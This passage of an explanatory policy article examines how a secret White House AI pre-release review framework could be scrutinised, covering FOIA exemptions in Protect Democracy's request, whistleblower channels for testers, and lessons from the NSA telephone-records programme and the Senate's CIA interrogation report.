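On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, records identifying trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. They also reached an agreement that month. In its letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.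 The refusal may not have broken the agreement, because agreeing to produce records doesn't usually stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

Protect Democracy posted the letter on its website along with the government's Vaughn index. A Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, describes each record an agency is withholding and gives the legal reason. Without one, the requester would have to argue about documents it knows nothing about. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the index gave the framework's title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

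The 28 messages in the index to AI companies about trusted partners are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners to use a model more than a month before they finished the framework. The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy still asked for them in its narrowed request. Either officials had given companies no written terms, or the search missed them, or the index lists them under another description.

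Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### The exemptions

In a FOIA case, the judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the records, and the agency has to show that an exemption applies. Judges defer more on national security and often accept a detailed, plausible statement from officials. They can also read the records privately, which would take an afternoon for the 60 pages at issue.

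The claim under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, may still hold even though the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency head, the deputy or the senior official for classification takes part in or directs the decision for that document. The framework is dated 31 July, and the request arrived a week later. If officials classified the framework after the request arrived, the judge can ask who made the decision and whether they followed this rule.

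Exemption 3 covers records that another law requires agencies to withhold. The government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which requires it to keep secret the warning signs of attacks and the defensive measures that companies share with it. This claim looks weak for the seven-page framework, which officials wrote and then showed to companies, unless it repeats threat information that companies had supplied. A list of customers is also not obviously a warning sign of an attack.

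The government has a stronger claim to withhold the trusted partners' names under Exemption 4. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, this exemption protects trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone. A developer's customer list can easily qualify. Protect Democracy could reply that officials decided which customers to clear, so the final list reflects a government decision and is not simply information from a company. A judge might let officials withhold the names but still ask them to release any selection criteria in the messages.

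Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications, and the government claims privilege under it for advice to the president, discussions before a decision, and legal advice. The draft executive order fits this exemption fairly well, because it was unfinished and included legal discussion. The framework fits less well. The White House called it complete, so it no longer looks like part of a discussion before a decision, and officials had gone through it with companies that have their own interests to protect.

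The privilege for advice to the president can cover finished documents too. The administration also used it to withhold the attorney general's memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). But that memo advised the president on a decision, while the framework tells companies how to deal with agencies. In 2013 a judge in the same Washington court rejected a similar claim over a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as policy. According to The Daily Signal, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, argues that the cyber director's office and the other agencies can't claim executive privilege. His argument probably goes too far, because the privilege can cover records that advisers prepare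 for the president.

Even a complete victory in a FOIA lawsuit would give the public only the rules. The judge decides whether the government must release records, and cannot correct a bad threshold or order a new test.

Other lawsuits face different obstacles. Eleven days after the Fable 5 order, the company Legion LegalTech sued the government, and Protect Democracy cites its complaint as evidence of the ninety-minute deadline. Officials lifted the controls a week later, and judges often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in effect. In other cases, the government can refuse to give a court secret evidence. The Supreme Court approved this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The families saw it about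 fifty years later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

### Channels for insiders

The people who run a secret test are the most likely to notice if it is faulty. Their legal protection for reporting a fault depends on who employs them and whom they tell.

| Who has the concern | Where they can report it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency employee with classified evidence | An inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees | Policy disagreements don't count |
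| A CAISSI employee with unclassified evidence | An inspector general, Congress or, in many cases, the press | Only certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger count |
| An employee of a civilian agency's contractor | An inspector general, Congress, its auditors or a contract official | The law doesn't protect a report to the press |
| A safety employee at a frontier developer in California | The state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | The risk must be catastrophic, or the company must have broken the state's AI law |

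At the NSA, for example, a tester could report an "urgent concern" about classified intelligence work under a 1998 law. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the tester can still go to the committees after notifying the inspector general and getting instructions on how to contact the committees securely. An urgent concern has to involve a serious problem, such as a flagrant abuse or a violation of law. An answer key that rejected correct solutions might qualify as a serious deficiency. A complaint that the director had set the threshold too high could fail, because officials might call it a policy disagreement.

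Officials have kept a whistleblower complaint from Congress before. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from the intelligence committees until late September, after the dispute had become public. Trump removed the inspector general the following April.

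Employees have more freedom to disclose evidence that is unclassified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights. The government fired him for disclosing restricted but unclassified information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's regulation could not remove his legal protection, because only a statute or an order from the president could. An official at CAISI who released a withheld assessment might have a similar defence if the assessment showed a substantial and specific danger to the public. The defence would be weaker if the assessment contained a company's trade secrets, which a criminal statute forbids officials to disclose.

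The law also forbids agencies to revoke someone's clearance as punishment for a proper report. But if that happens, intelligence employees generally can't go to court. They have to rely on inspectors general and an internal review panel, and losing a clearance can end a career before the review is finished. Someone who gives classified information to a newspaper has no whistleblower protection, even if the information shows a crime.

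Different laws protect different private-sector employees. Since January 2026, California has protected frontier developers' employees who work on the most serious safety risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Other staff have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct by the company. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees nationwide who report serious AI security flaws or dangers and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

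### The telephone-records programme

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records was a long test of closed oversight. From 2001, the agency collected records of an enormous number of domestic calls. The records included phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

Many people with clearances had approved the programme. Justice Department lawyers supported it, and in May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed it. The court's judges renewed the approval about every 90 days. The intelligence committees of both houses knew about the programme. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, officials wrote a classified description for all members to read, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

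The court heard only the government's side. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard for suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that a central privacy safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The closed system did correct this error, but only after more than two years and only because the government reported itself.

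In June 2013 the press published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-member agency, examined the programme and concluded in a January 2014 report, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise it. The board also noted that the court had not written an opinion explaining its reasons for finding that the statute authorised the programme until August 2013, seven years after the first approval and two months after the leak.

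The board checked the government's claims of success against classified case files. It found no threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In one case the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board saw no evidence of bad faith by officials, and the two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. In 2015 an appeals court also found the programme unlawful, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

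All five members of the board had clearances, so people inside the system could see the programme's faults. The board differed from the earlier overseers mainly in its independence and its willingness to check each claimed success, and by then the public was demanding an answer. The 2015 law that ended the programme also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue against the government. For AI, officials could similarly ask a cleared specialist to argue that a benchmark was wrong.

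The comparison with the NSA's telephone programme applies better to the White House framework than to the questions in a hacking test. The programme's worst mistake was a secret interpretation of a law. If it had been published, any lawyer could have criticised it without knowing whose calls the NSA was studying. But people may be unable to criticise a test question without seeing it.

### The Senate's report on CIA interrogation

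People with classified access have also exposed serious wrongdoing. In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the September 2001 attacks. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. They found that each of the 20 examples the CIA had cited most often as proof that brutal interrogation worked was wrong in some fundamental respect. The committee also found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. Outsiders could not have reached these findings because the evidence was in secret cables.

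The CIA and most Republicans on the committee disputed many of the report's conclusions, particularly that the interrogations had produced no unique intelligence. The investigation depended on earlier leaks, since the press had reported on secret prisons in 2005 and on destroyed interrogation videotapes in 2007. CIA employees improperly searched computer files that the agency had set aside for the committee's staff, and the director later apologised. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, nearly six years after the investigation began, and the full report of more than 6,000 pages is still classified.

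The Senate staff succeeded because they read the underlying records instead of relying on briefings, which had misled the committee for years. A committee could check an AI test the same way, and much faster. Alder's invented test has only 40 tasks, so within weeks a few cleared specialists could solve them independently, compare their solutions with the answer key and read the records of the model's attempts. The committee would need to choose those specialists itself and get the complete files from the NSA.
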